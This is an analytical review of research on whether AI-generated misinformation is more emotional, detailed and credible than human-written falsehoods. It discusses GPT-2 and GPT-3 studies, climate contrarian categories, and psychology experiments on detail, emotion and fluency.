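# Emotion, Detail and the Credibility of AI-Generated Misinformation

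## The claim and what it would take to show it

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content produced by a generative AI system. Much of the research on it studies text from large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of human writing and then continue or answer whatever a user types. In 2019, researchers were already testing whether people would believe false news from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Later studies have covered newer models and other subjects, including COVID-19, elections and climate change.

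*Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) summarizes this research in a sentence that makes three claims: AI-generated misinformation has more emotional expressions than human-created content, it has more detail, and these differences make it "appear more credible".

- AI-generated misinformation contains more emotion and more detail than human misinformation.
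- Readers find it more credible.
- They find it more credible because of the emotion and the detail.

A study can settle one of these without settling the other two. For instance, comparing the wording of texts requires no readers. *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared human-written falsehoods about COVID-19 with GPT-3's versions of the same falsehoods and found more emotion and more detail in GPT-3's versions. The study then tested the texts with a detection program and the kind of checklist that journalists recommend for spotting bad information. It did not ask a sample of readers how credible the texts seemed.

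Experiments on readers leave a different gap. Even if people rate an AI article above a human one, the rating does not show which of the many differences between AI and human text caused it. Length and formality are candidates. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026) found that three newer models all wrote longer and more formal false news in Portuguese than human authors did. Clarity is another candidate, but in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), a survey of more than 600 people, participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more captivating than human ones, yet rated the two about equally for competence and trustworthiness. Readers can therefore notice a difference in the writing without finding the text more credible.

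Showing the cause takes a different kind of experiment, one that changes the emotion or the detail while keeping the underlying claim and as much of the rest as possible the same, and then checks whether the ratings change. Emotion and detail also need to be tested separately, though the usual summary groups them together. A paragraph full of figures can be quite flat in tone, and readers might well take the figures as evidence and the anger as a warning sign. In that case, a text with more of both might seem no more credible than before.

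It is also unsettled whether readers find AI-generated misinformation more credible than the human-written kind. If they don't, there is no credibility advantage for emotion and detail to explain. Participants in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) trusted fake news from AI and from human writers about equally on climate, gender and vaccines, with one exception in the AI's favour. Participants in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024) rated AI-generated fake news as 19.67% less accurate than human-written fake news.

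### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Zhou and colleagues also use "misinformation" as the umbrella term, but Galaz, Metzler and colleagues (2023), in *AI could create a perfect storm of climate misinformation*, reserve it for unintentional inaccuracy. The broad sense suits language models better, because readers usually can't tell the intention from the text. For example, a lobby group can post a paragraph to deceive people, and a reader who believes it can then share the same paragraph.

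Synthetic text is text from a language model, with or without human editing. The amount of editing matters when studies disagree. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes a survey that used the model's news stories without human selection and with only simple automated cleaning. A propagandist who generates twenty stories and publishes the best one is also using synthetic text, and that story will probably be more convincing than the average of the twenty.

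Detail means the names, affiliations, places, figures, quotations, causes and steps that a writer or a program adds to a claim. Jiawei Zhou, the lead researcher on *Synthetic Lies*, gave an example in Georgia Tech's April 2023 press release, *Misinformation Detection Models are Vulnerable to ChatGPT and Other LLMs*. Zhou had asked GPT-3 to explain how COVID-19 vaccines could cause cancer. The answer mentioned a researcher, an institute, medical records and a demographically diverse sample. The false claim was unchanged, but it now came with details that looked checkable. Zhou found the result persuasive even as a specialist, though that is one person's impression and not a measurement.

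Emotional expression is emotion in the wording of a text, which is not the same as what the reader feels. "The dam will fail tonight" contains hardly any emotional words, but it would frighten anyone living below the dam. A program that counts emotional words will miss that fear, which is one reason comparing texts cannot replace testing readers.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

"More credible" can refer to any of at least five different outcomes that studies of AI-generated misinformation report, and readers can easily confuse them.

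Perceived credibility is a reader's rating of how believable, accurate or trustworthy a text is. In the GPT-2 survey, the researchers asked separately whether a story was believable, accurate and clear, each on a scale from 1 to 4, to learn what people meant when they called a story credible. A reader's answers to these questions can differ. Members of the same research group wrote for Brookings that readers could spot grammatical or factual errors in AI text and still conclude that the story was authentic.

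Discernment is how well a reader separates true items from false ones. Measuring it requires both kinds, because someone who calls every statement false will catch every falsehood but has no discernment. Discernment is also different from the ability to tell whether a machine wrote the text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) summarises an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They were still good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 when a human had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. Both scores cover only false tweets, so a measure of discernment would also need the scores for true ones.

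The most striking numbers tend to come from asking people to guess who wrote a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experimental literature, mentions a study in which about 94% of people who read political messages written by GPT thought a human had written them. This figure measures how human the messages seemed, not whether readers agreed with them, so the survey does not count authorship guesses as a persuasion outcome. It does allow that AI text might persuade more easily when it goes undetected.

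Persuasion is a measured change in belief, attitude or intention after reading, usually compared with a control group that read something else or nothing. It is a harder test than credibility. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's news stories from human ones, and that reading the stories did little to change their views on policy.

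Willingness to share is also distinct, since people may share things they doubt or keep quiet about things they believe. Al Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots* recounts that the GPT-2 researchers asked readers whether a story was credible and, separately, whether they would share it on social media.

A climate example shows how the five can differ. *A game changer for misinformation*, by Galaz, Daume and Marklund, quotes a tweet that GPT-3 wrote when prompted for climate denial about the Australian bushfires. It said that "the bushfire events are just a part of life here". One reader might rate the tweet as highly believable but have already held that view, so the tweet has not persuaded them. They correctly guess that a bot wrote it and do not repost it. Another reader might find it absurd and repost it to mock it. Only the reader who finds the tweet less credible shares it. Measuring either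 reader's discernment would also require their judgments of some true statements about the fires.

### How the claim took shape

The claim grew out of studies designed to answer other questions. In their 2020 GPT-2 experiments, Kreps and colleagues tested whether synthetic news on foreign policy was credible and whether it could shift opinion. They compared AI text with an original story, looked at the effect of readers' partisanship, and tried models of different sizes. They did not compare texts by how emotional or detailed they were.

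Three years later, Zhou and colleagues published their text comparison. They cited the GPT-2 experiments as evidence that people find AI news at least as credible as human articles, and they gave this as a reason to worry about what language models could do. Their own finding was about emotion and detail in GPT-3 texts about the pandemic, whereas the GPT-2 experiments used articles about foreign policy. Nobody had yet shown that the features found in the GPT-3 texts explained the credibility ratings of the GPT-2 articles.

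Warnings about climate misinformation followed within months. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, a research institute at Stockholm University, and the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics prepared a brief for the Nobel Prize Summit in Washington in May 2023. Its chapter on generative AI has three headings: accessibility, sophistication and persuasion. Accessibility means that anyone can now get these tools, some of which run on a laptop. Sophistication means that the tools can do more than copy and paste a slogan. They can write long articles in an authoritative tone, or many different messages that push the same story, each adjusted to its audience.

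Galaz and colleagues are more careful about persuasion than the later summaries are. They cite an experiment in which AI messages were as persuasive as human ones, and readers sometimes judged the AI messages more factual and logical. They also cite the GPT-2 result that opinions hardly changed, and they conclude that it is too early to assess how far generative AI will allow persuasion at scale. If readers respond to messages because they seem more factual and logical, that fits the part of the claim about detail better than the part about emotion. Galaz and colleagues discuss emotion elsewhere in the brief, but mostly as something that catches attention and drives sharing, which are different from credibility.

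By 2026, the findings about language had been combined with a claim about credibility. Rodrigues and colleagues, summarising the GPT-3 study, write that its more emotional and more cognitive language "may enhance its perceived credibility". Cognitive language here means words for reasoning, such as those that mark causes or insight. The 2026 paper on climate misinformation in the Global South makes the claim without "may". Its wording on emotion and detail resembles Zhou and colleagues' report of their findings, but it omits the pandemic and adds an effect on credibility that their study did not measure. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* likewise tells a general audience that chatbots make climate misinformation sound more credible.

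The COVID-19 findings may also hold for climate. Zhou and colleagues expected general patterns, such as the tendency to add detail, to hold for other topics, but they offered this as a belief and invited others to test it with other models. Few people have tested it on climate. For their review, *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Schäfer, Chen and colleagues searched a large database of scholarly work and found 976 publications, of which 57 dealt with AI and communication about climate change. They report that most research in the area treats AI as a tool for producing or analysing climate communication, and that far fewer studies examine how it affects the spread of climate misinformation. There are documented cases of AI being used for such misinformation. DeSmog's *The ABCs of AI and Environmental Misinformation* (2024) describes how the Texas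 Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, used AI in March 2023 to make a picture of a dead whale and wind turbines. But because that case involves an image, it is not evidence about the effect of emotional or detailed wording.

### Sorting climate claims: the CARDS categories

Climate misinformation is not all of one type, and a finding about one type may not carry over to another. Researchers often sort it with CARDS, short for Computer-Assisted Recognition of climate change Denial and Skepticism. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, built the scheme by reading thousands of paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. It has five main categories:

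1. It is not happening.
2. It is not us.
3. It is not bad.
4. Solutions will not work.
5. The science or the scientists cannot be trusted.

Two real posts from *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* show the range of these categories. One cites a freezing morning in some southern districts as evidence against global warming, which puts it in the first category. The other says its author will believe in climate change once the elite stop building mansions on the coast. It belongs to the fifth category because it attacks people rather than the evidence. The bushfire tweet would probably go under "it is not bad". Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) revised the categories in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, adding one for claims that the world needs fossil fuels and separating attacks on the science from attacks on scientists.

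CARDS sorts claims by what they assert, not by whether they are true. Some entries are positions that mainstream experts also hold, such as that carbon capture is unproven. Others are facts that mislead only when someone draws the wrong conclusion from them, for example that climate science is worthless because climate models are uncertain. Coan and colleagues therefore warn that a program which recognises these claims cannot detect misinformation on its own. Detail raises the same difficulty. A post about a cold morning can give the right town, date and temperature, pass a fact-check on each, and still mislead people about global warming.

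## Why emotion and detail might make a falsehood believable

A post that gives the town, date and temperature of a cold morning sounds better informed than one that mentions only a cold morning, even though the added details cannot make its story more probable. Psychologists have studied this mismatch for decades and have also tested the effects of concrete wording and emotion. Their experiments used court cases, trivia and news headlines, not AI text. Some results suggest that emotion and detail should make a falsehood more believable, and others suggest the opposite.

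### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule states that two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain wind farm shut down last winter, and that ice causes half of all such shutdowns. The chance that the farm shut down because of ice is then 5%. In general, P(A and B) equals P(A) multiplied by the probability of B given A, which is at most 1, so adding a detail to a claim can't make it more probable. If a claim comes with five details, and each is 90% likely to be right given everything before it, the whole story is about 59% as probable as the bare claim.

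Adding detail to a claim can't make it more probable, but people often judge that it does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits and treat the fit as a probability. When they removed the sketch of Linda's character and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone avoided this error. So extra detail makes a claim more believable only when it suits what the reader already has in mind.

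Another of their experiments is closer to how people read news. In April 1982, half of 245 students estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group, whose scenario also included a Russian invasion of Poland, gave an average of 0.47%.

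The earthquake makes the flood more believable by giving it a cause. Tversky and Kahneman tested this effect by asking students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of the students, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to a lawyer's guesses about motive, which can make a case more coherent even though such additions "can only lower probability". A false climate story that supplies a mechanism or a motive has the same advantage over a bare denial.

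Some psychologists object that the Linda problem is partly about language, because readers may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, in which case choosing the longer description is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more likely. In another version, the share making the error fell to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The objection has less force against the flood experiment, because each participant saw only one version and so could not read it as excluding the other.

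### Detail as a sign that the witness was there

Under the conjunction rule, adding details to a story cannot make it more probable, but readers also judge whoever is telling it. Before anyone testifies, a man is less likely to have dropped a box of sweets and a can of cola than to have dropped something. Once a witness mentions the sweets and the cola, a juror might reasonably conclude that the witness was paying attention.

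In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment on whether detail makes testimony more persuasive, published in 1989 with the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which a prosecution eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence eyewitness said it was someone else. In one version the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in another, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness also admitted to not remembering the items, 47% of students who read the vague version voted guilty, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed one.

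When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that the students were comparing the witnesses' memories and assuming that a witness who remembered the sweets probably remembered the face too. Some mock jurors gave this reason themselves in an earlier paper, *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988). It may be a bad reason, because Bell cites research in which people who identified a culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details than people who got it wrong.

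A social media post is unlikely to produce anything like the large drop from 47% to 6%. Bell reports that minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty in four later studies. People reading a post also rarely have a second witness who admits to forgetting.

### Concrete wording

A writer can also make a claim more concrete without adding information. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judged trivia statements more likely to be true when the wording was concrete. For example, the false claim "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than the same claim with "is by" in place of "wrote". Hansen and Wänke thought concrete statements seemed truer because they were more vivid.

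The result did not hold up well when Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the first experiment, with guidance from the original researchers, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019). The original had 46 participants and an effect size of 0.48, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people. They found effect sizes of 0.08 among 246 students tested in person and 0.11 among 220 people online, and neither was statistically significant. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students gave concrete statements an average of 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54.

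This failure weakens the idea that vivid wording alone makes a claim seem true. It provides little evidence about detail, because changing "is by" to "wrote" adds no name, place or figure. Concrete wording may still affect other outcomes. *Concrete language enhances sharing of social media posts* (2025) found that concrete wording increased sharing, and left its effect on belief to future research.

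### Is it sensible to trust detail?

Relying on detail to judge honesty makes sense if honest accounts contain more of it. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. The first three used 64 written statements from students about what they had just been doing on campus. Half of the students told the truth. The other half had just acted out the theft of an exam and described an ordinary quarter of an hour instead. Trained coders found an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the true statements and 3.5 in the false ones.

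In the second and third studies, which had a total of 338 participants, people who judged truthfulness in any way they liked could not tell true statements from false ones. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated the true statements 27 on average and the false ones 25. People who rated only how detailed the statements were gave the true ones an average of 37 and the false ones 15. In a later study, interviewers scored 44 people on detail from 0 to 10 as they spoke, and counted anyone who scored 6 or more as truthful. They correctly classified 91% of the honest accounts and 67% of the deceptive ones.

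These results show that detail can be a good cue, but not that people use it unprompted. Participants who judged freely saw the same details and did no better than chance. The usual explanation of AI misinformation's credibility depends on readers giving weight to detail without being told to, but Verschuere and colleagues had to instruct people to do it.

A replication weakens the case for relying on detail alone. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, tested 549 people. Those who judged only detail were right 67% of the time with an explicit rule for turning their score into a verdict, and 62.4% of the time without one. People who combined detail with three other cues were right 64.2% of the time. Ignoring the other cues therefore brings little or no benefit, although every group used detail and did better than guessing.

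The cue also works only in some settings. Verschuere and colleagues studied memories of recent events, which honest people could describe in detail. They suggest that other cues may work better for fake news, and that liars with more at stake may add details on purpose. *Truth or lie* (2023) also found that true statements were longer than false ones, but mentions an earlier study with the opposite result, in which writers had to convince a partner of an opinion that nobody could verify. Much misinformation is closer to that persuasion task than to an account of a recent event. Concrete wording doesn't reliably separate honest people from liars either. *Linguistic concreteness of statements of true and false intentions* analysed transcripts from 528 people describing their plans and found no link between concreteness and truth.

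### What happens when detail becomes cheap

Detail is evidence that a claim is true partly because inventing good details takes a person some effort. A language model removes most of that effort, so detail becomes weaker evidence. An example with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a reader sees 100 honest accounts and 100 invented ones, and 80 of the honest accounts and 20 of the invented ones are detailed. Seeing detail then raises the chance that an account is true from 50% to 80%, because 80 of the 100 detailed accounts are honest. If fabrication gets easier and 68 of the invented accounts are detailed, the same 80 honest accounts are among 148 detailed ones, and seeing detail raises the chance to only about 54%.

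The same calculation in odds form is

odds after seeing detail = odds before × (share of honest accounts with detail ÷ share of invented accounts with detail)

The ratio on the right is 80/20 = 4 in the first case and 80/68, or about 1.18, in the second. If the ratio were 1, detail would be no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, though 68% is close to the 67.8% rate of added detail that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-3's misinformation. For comparison, the interviewers in Verschuere and colleagues' study accepted 91% of honest people and 33% of liars. At those rates, a reader who started at even odds would think an accepted person about 73% likely to be honest.

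Readers may not notice the change. Someone who learned to trust detail in the first situation would keep treating a detailed account as 80% likely to be true when the right figure was 54%. They would also underestimate plain accounts, which have a 20% chance of being true in the first situation but about 38% in the second, because fewer of the fabrications are plain.

Details are just as easy to check when a language model can invent them easily. A reader can search for an institute that the model made up, and a fact-checker can look up a false name or figure. A liar facing an interviewer therefore has reason to avoid such details, but an anonymous account posting to strangers has much less to fear, because most of them will never check.

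### Emotion in the reader

The argument that emotion makes falsehoods believable starts from dual-process theories, which distinguish quick gut feelings from slower, deliberate reasoning. If people usually catch falsehoods by reasoning, those who go by their feelings should believe more of them. A competing theory, motivated cognition, is that reasoning itself leads people to believe falsehoods, because they use it to defend what their political side already believes.

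Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, tested the first idea in two ways. They first asked 409 people how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, then had them rate the accuracy of 20 real and fake headlines from 1 to 4. People in a more emotional state believed more fake news, whether the emotions were positive or negative. In the researchers' model, the average rating of a fake headline was about 1.5 for people with the lowest negative-emotion scores and 2.45 for those with the highest. Belief in real news hardly varied with emotion. Feeling interested or attentive, which is closer to thinking than to emotion, had no clear link with belief in fake news.

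Because that study only measured moods, it couldn't show that they caused the belief. Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people. Some participants read that emotion leads to good decisions and that they should rely on it when assessing the headlines. Others got the same advice about reason, and in three of the experiments a control group got neither. The people told to rely on emotion believed more fake headlines than either other group, but not more real ones. According to *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of this literature, the effect appeared whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics, which fits dual-process theory better than motivated cognition.

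The four experiments by Martel and colleagues are good evidence about how people read, but not about emotional writing, because every group judged headlines from the same pool and only the instructions differed. Applying the findings to AI text requires assuming that emotional wording makes readers rely on their feelings, which the experiments did not test.

Emotional reactions to particular headlines are harder to interpret. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues found that people were generally worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines provoked more emotion, except when that emotion was anger. One possible reason is that a false story can anger both readers who believe it and readers who recognise it as false. Asking people to suppress or rethink their emotions while judging headlines did not improve their discernment.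 If emotional reactions were causing the errors, we would expect controlling them to help at least a little.

### Emotion in the text as a warning

Strong language can also make readers suspicious. Someone who sees "horrifying" and "outrage" in a headline may conclude that the writer is trying to manipulate them. Some people have been taught to think this way, and Google has shown millions of users videos that warn about emotional manipulation.

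Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, point out that earlier work on emotional language compared posts that made different claims, so people may have been responding to the subject rather than the wording. A false story about a murdered child, for example, will contain more emotional words than one about tax rates. They therefore wrote high-emotion and low-emotion versions of each false headline, with the same core claim, and tested them in two experiments with about 1,000 people each. People believed the emotional version less when no fact-check was attached.

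A third analysis, of 509 people who had rated both true and false headlines, found that emotional wording reduced belief in false claims more than in true ones, which made people better at telling them apart. This is nearly the opposite of the assumption in the usual summary of AI misinformation. However, the first two experiments used only negative emotion, and headlines are much shorter than the articles and long posts that language models can write.

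The results of Phillips and colleagues are compatible with those of Martel and colleagues. People who rely on gut feeling may believe more fake news, but an emotional headline may still make them wary. Which effect is stronger could depend on how strong the wording is. A slightly worried tone might affect readers without their noticing it, but they would easily notice a line of capital letters and exclamation marks.

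Doubt about sensational claims may also fade. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* reports on research in which sensational wording made people sceptical at first, but they later came to believe the claims. An experiment that asks for ratings straight after reading would record only the initial doubt.

### Fluency: a rival explanation

Apart from any emotion or added detail, AI text might seem credible because it feels easy to take in, a quality called processing fluency. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review evidence that people like things more, and are more inclined to think statements true, when processing them feels easy. Repetition is the best-known example, since a statement is easier to process the second time. Henderson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which repeated statements seemed truer than new ones,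 with an effect size of 0.59 in studies done on paper and 0.30 in those done on computers.

Even without emotional language or invented details, text from language models is often easy to read, because they write grammatical, well-organised prose by default. They can also make a claim familiar without either, by producing many differently worded versions of one story that a reader may see several times.

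If AI-generated falsehoods are more credible than human ones because they are more fluent, correcting the grammar and structure of a clumsy human falsehood should make it more credible, even if the editor adds no facts. Removing the extra names and figures from an AI version should barely reduce its credibility, and might even increase it, because a paragraph full of institutes and percentages is harder to read. If detail is the cause instead, correcting the human text should help little, and the AI text should lose its advantage once the extra names and figures are removed.

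These features tend to occur together. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (Nan, 2026) lists fluency, narrative coherence and personalisation among the reasons AI health misinformation might persuade people. It also notes that models often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to a false claim instead of just repeating it. A causal explanation is a detail in the sense that Tversky and Kahneman studied, but it also makes a text easier to follow, so we can't tell from comparing ordinary AI and human texts whether the detail or the clarity is responsible. The survey in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* also found that clearer writing doesn't guarantee more trust.

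## How AI-generated misinformation differs from the human text it is based on

Most of the evidence that AI-generated misinformation is more emotional and more detailed than human-written misinformation comes from Zhou and colleagues. They used a paired design, matching each of GPT-3's texts about COVID-19 to a human text that made the same claim. Without the pairing, a difference in emotion might only mean that one set of texts covered more upsetting subjects.

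### Building the pairs

Zhou and colleagues started with three published collections of English-language COVID-19 misinformation, which together contained 12,408 items (6,768 news stories and 5,640 social media posts). Human annotators had labelled the items false after consulting fact-checked sources. Most items date from before late June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users, so the researchers assumed that people had written all of them.

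The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups documents whose words tend to occur together, to sort the items into five topics. They then took the 50 most typical documents from each topic, skipping long threads and fact-checkers' corrections. The resulting 250 documents included 97 news stories and 153 posts.

They reduced each document to a few elements, using a distinction from narrative theory between a story and the way someone tells it:

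- **Story:** the core claim, such as that boiling water kills the virus.
- **Purpose:** to report something, give instructions or comment. There were 184 reports, 31 sets of instructions and 35 commentaries.
- **Evidence:** whatever the text offers in support, such as a photo, a memo or a research study. Of the 250 documents, 112 mentioned some.
- **Type:** a news item or an ordinary post.

Two researchers coded purpose and evidence separately and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each summary became two prompts, one asking for news and one for a post, whatever the type of the original document. GPT-3 therefore wrote 500 texts, 250 of each type, averaging 119 tokens, or about 90 words.

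One human-written item claimed that sunlight and hot drinks neutralise the virus and that masks don't work. GPT-3's news version credited these claims to a new study from the University of Southampton. Its post version warned that misinformation was widespread and recommended washing hands and wearing a mask. Zhou and colleagues give this post as an example of AI misinformation, although it contradicts most of the original. The one claim it keeps is that the virus is life-threatening only for high-risk groups.

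### What the word counts found

To compare the wording, the researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words belonging to psychological categories. For most categories, the score is the percentage of a text's words that belong to it. They then calculated the relative difference between the average scores:

D = (AI − human) ÷ human

Emotional words made up 3.06% of the human texts and 4.27% of the AI texts, a relative increase of about 40%. The table gives the main results, with an asterisk where the difference was not statistically significant.

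| Category | Human (% of words) | AI (% of words) | D, all pairs | D, news | D, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emotion | 3.06 | 4.27 | +39% | +27% | +46% |
| Positive emotion | 1.36 | 2.04 | +50% | +21%* | +64% |
| Negative emotion | 1.67 | 2.17 | +30% | +30%* | +30% |
| Anxiety | 0.34 | 0.55 | +59% | +20%* | +107% |
| Cognitive words | 5.80 | 8.57 | +48% | +43% | +51% |
| Words of seeing | 1.51 | 1.05 | −31% | −43% | −15%* |
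| Informal words | 0.75 | 0.08 | −89% | −80% | −90% |

These percentages can make the differences sound larger than they are. In a 90-word text, the 39% increase in emotional words amounts to about one extra word. The 89% drop in informal words is from less than one word in a hundred to less than one in a thousand. The share of emotional words also varied a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points, so many human texts were more emotional than many AI ones.

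Emotional words rose by 46% in posts and 27% in news, and most of that gap comes from positive emotion. Negative emotion rose by 30% in both types, but the result was statistically significant only for posts. This may be because there were fewer pairs of news stories, since a smaller sample needs a larger difference to reach significance. The published averages imply that the word counts compared 97 pairs of news stories and 153 pairs of posts.

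LIWC also gives each text an overall tone score from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and here the human and AI texts did not differ significantly, averaging 30 and 33. The score measures the balance between positive and negative words, not the amount of emotion. For example, *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), which compares human writing with that of six language models, reports tone scores near zero for human texts expressing anger, fear or sadness. Adding one cheerful word and one gloomy word to a paragraph makes it more emotional but barely changes its tone. GPT-3's texts therefore contained more emotional words without being clearly more positive or negative overall.

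Cognitive words increased more consistently than emotion, with large increases in both news and posts. The category includes words for causes, insight, uncertainty, contrasts, and gaps between how things are and how they should be. Words for causes rose by 50%. They are especially relevant to credibility because a cause, the earthquake, made the flood seem more likely in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The usual summary covers emotion and detail but omits this language of reasoning. Words expressing certainty did not differ significantly.

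Some of the reasoning and hedging may come from texts that cast doubt on the claim they were supposed to promote. The post about hot drinks and masks describes what some people believe, then what others believe, and then gives "the truth". In a few others, GPT-3 wrote that it was sceptical or that no scientific evidence supported the claim. Such sentences contain many cognitive words but are unlikely to make the falsehood more convincing.

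### What the human coders found

LIWC has no category for detail in general, and a surname or the name of a hospital would not count towards any of the scores in the table. Three researchers therefore read the texts and noted how each AI version differed from its human partner. They grouped their notes into themes, and one of them then went through all 500 AI texts and marked which themes appeared in each:

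- 67.8% added detail.
- 29.6% drew conclusions.
- 28.2% had a personal, human-like tone.
- 13.2% stated uncertainty or limitations.

A text could count towards several of these categories. Drawing conclusions included summing up, treating a single event as part of a wider trend and calling on readers to act. Statements of uncertainty were often stock phrases, for example that more research is needed.

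In two examples, GPT-3 added detail to the human text. One human item claimed, "according to doctors", that steam destroys the virus in the nose. GPT-3's version instead cited a named infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, who explained to Fox News how steam loosens secretions. Another item briefly reported an assault at a temple in India, set off when a police officer tried to enforce a lockdown. In GPT-3's version, a group of men beat the officer with sticks, force him to the ground and keep kicking him.

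The 67.8% is the best available figure for added detail, but it comes from one person's final coding. That person knew that a machine had written the texts, and the paper reports a measure of agreement with a second coder only for the prompts. The other three percentages are harder to interpret because the coder did not count the same themes in the human texts. If 28% of the human texts also had a personal tone, the two groups would not differ in that respect. Zhou and colleagues reported finding no clear distinction in tone between the groups, since both could sound human and emotional.

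### More detail, but fewer dates and images

The coders' finding that the AI texts were more detailed seems to conflict with some of the word counts. More detailed texts might be expected to contain more description, but words related to seeing were 31% rarer in the AI texts. The researchers also used a program to find the words and phrases most distinctive of each group. In the human texts, these were dates and times, such as "Mar 20" and "pm", along with "image", "post" and "quote". In the AI texts, they were words like "said", "according", "government", "research" and "experts".

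The two sets of results are consistent because they concern different kinds of detail. GPT-3 mostly added names, affiliations, quotations and reasons, while the human items more often gave a date or pointed to a photo or video. Readers might therefore prefer the AI version if they are impressed by experts, or the human one if they want a date and a picture.

Words about seeing are also a poor measure of vividness. A sentence can be vivid without them, as in "They kicked him as he lay on the ground", and a sentence that has one, such as "a photo shows two doctors", may not be vivid. GPT-3 was also less likely to describe pictures, because it wrote from a short summary that might mention a photo and was not given the photo.

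The evidence about dates is weaker than it looks. Several phrases on the human list, including "paid mandatory", "close weeks march" and "starting march", match a single rumour that Florida was closing schools and workplaces in March 2020. The list also contains "qwertyu", a run of adjacent keys on a keyboard. With only 250 human documents, a rumour that appears a few times can make its wording look typical of human misinformation.

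### Problems with the comparison

Zhou and colleagues suggest that emotion may catch attention and encourage sharing, and that better reasoning could make a text seem more credible. Both suggestions remain guesses without ratings from readers.

The study's design also affects how much detail GPT-3 adds. When the researchers turned each document into a prompt, they deliberately removed modifiers and secondary details so that the model could choose its own. A model asked to expand a one-line claim into a news item has to add something, and news items normally contain people, places and quotations. A human writer given the same instructions might invent a researcher too. The result shows that GPT-3 readily invents details when it expands a summary, but not that it would invent more than a person would.

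The fairest test would give people the same short prompts as the models. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) had models write opening paragraphs from headlines, while the journalists had written theirs from the whole article. The researchers thought it would be better to have people write from the headline as well, but decided it would cost too much.

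Another option is to give the model the whole text. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 rewrite articles from a collection of 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022 in the style of another news outlet. All three models' versions had fewer names and far fewer numbers than the human articles. The models left out many more names and numbers than they added. DeepSeek's versions contained fewer of both even though they were considerably longer than the originals.

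This is the opposite of what the coders found in GPT-3's texts. The articles were ordinary news, not misinformation, and the models were instructed to keep to the facts, so they had little room to invent anything. Still, the result suggests that whether a model adds detail depends heavily on the task. Models have to add material when they start from a summary but tend to lose it when they start from a full article. Using a model to reword an existing falsehood might therefore make it less detailed. Emotion did not depend on the task in the same way, since Johansen and Baumann found that all three models made the news more emotionally charged.

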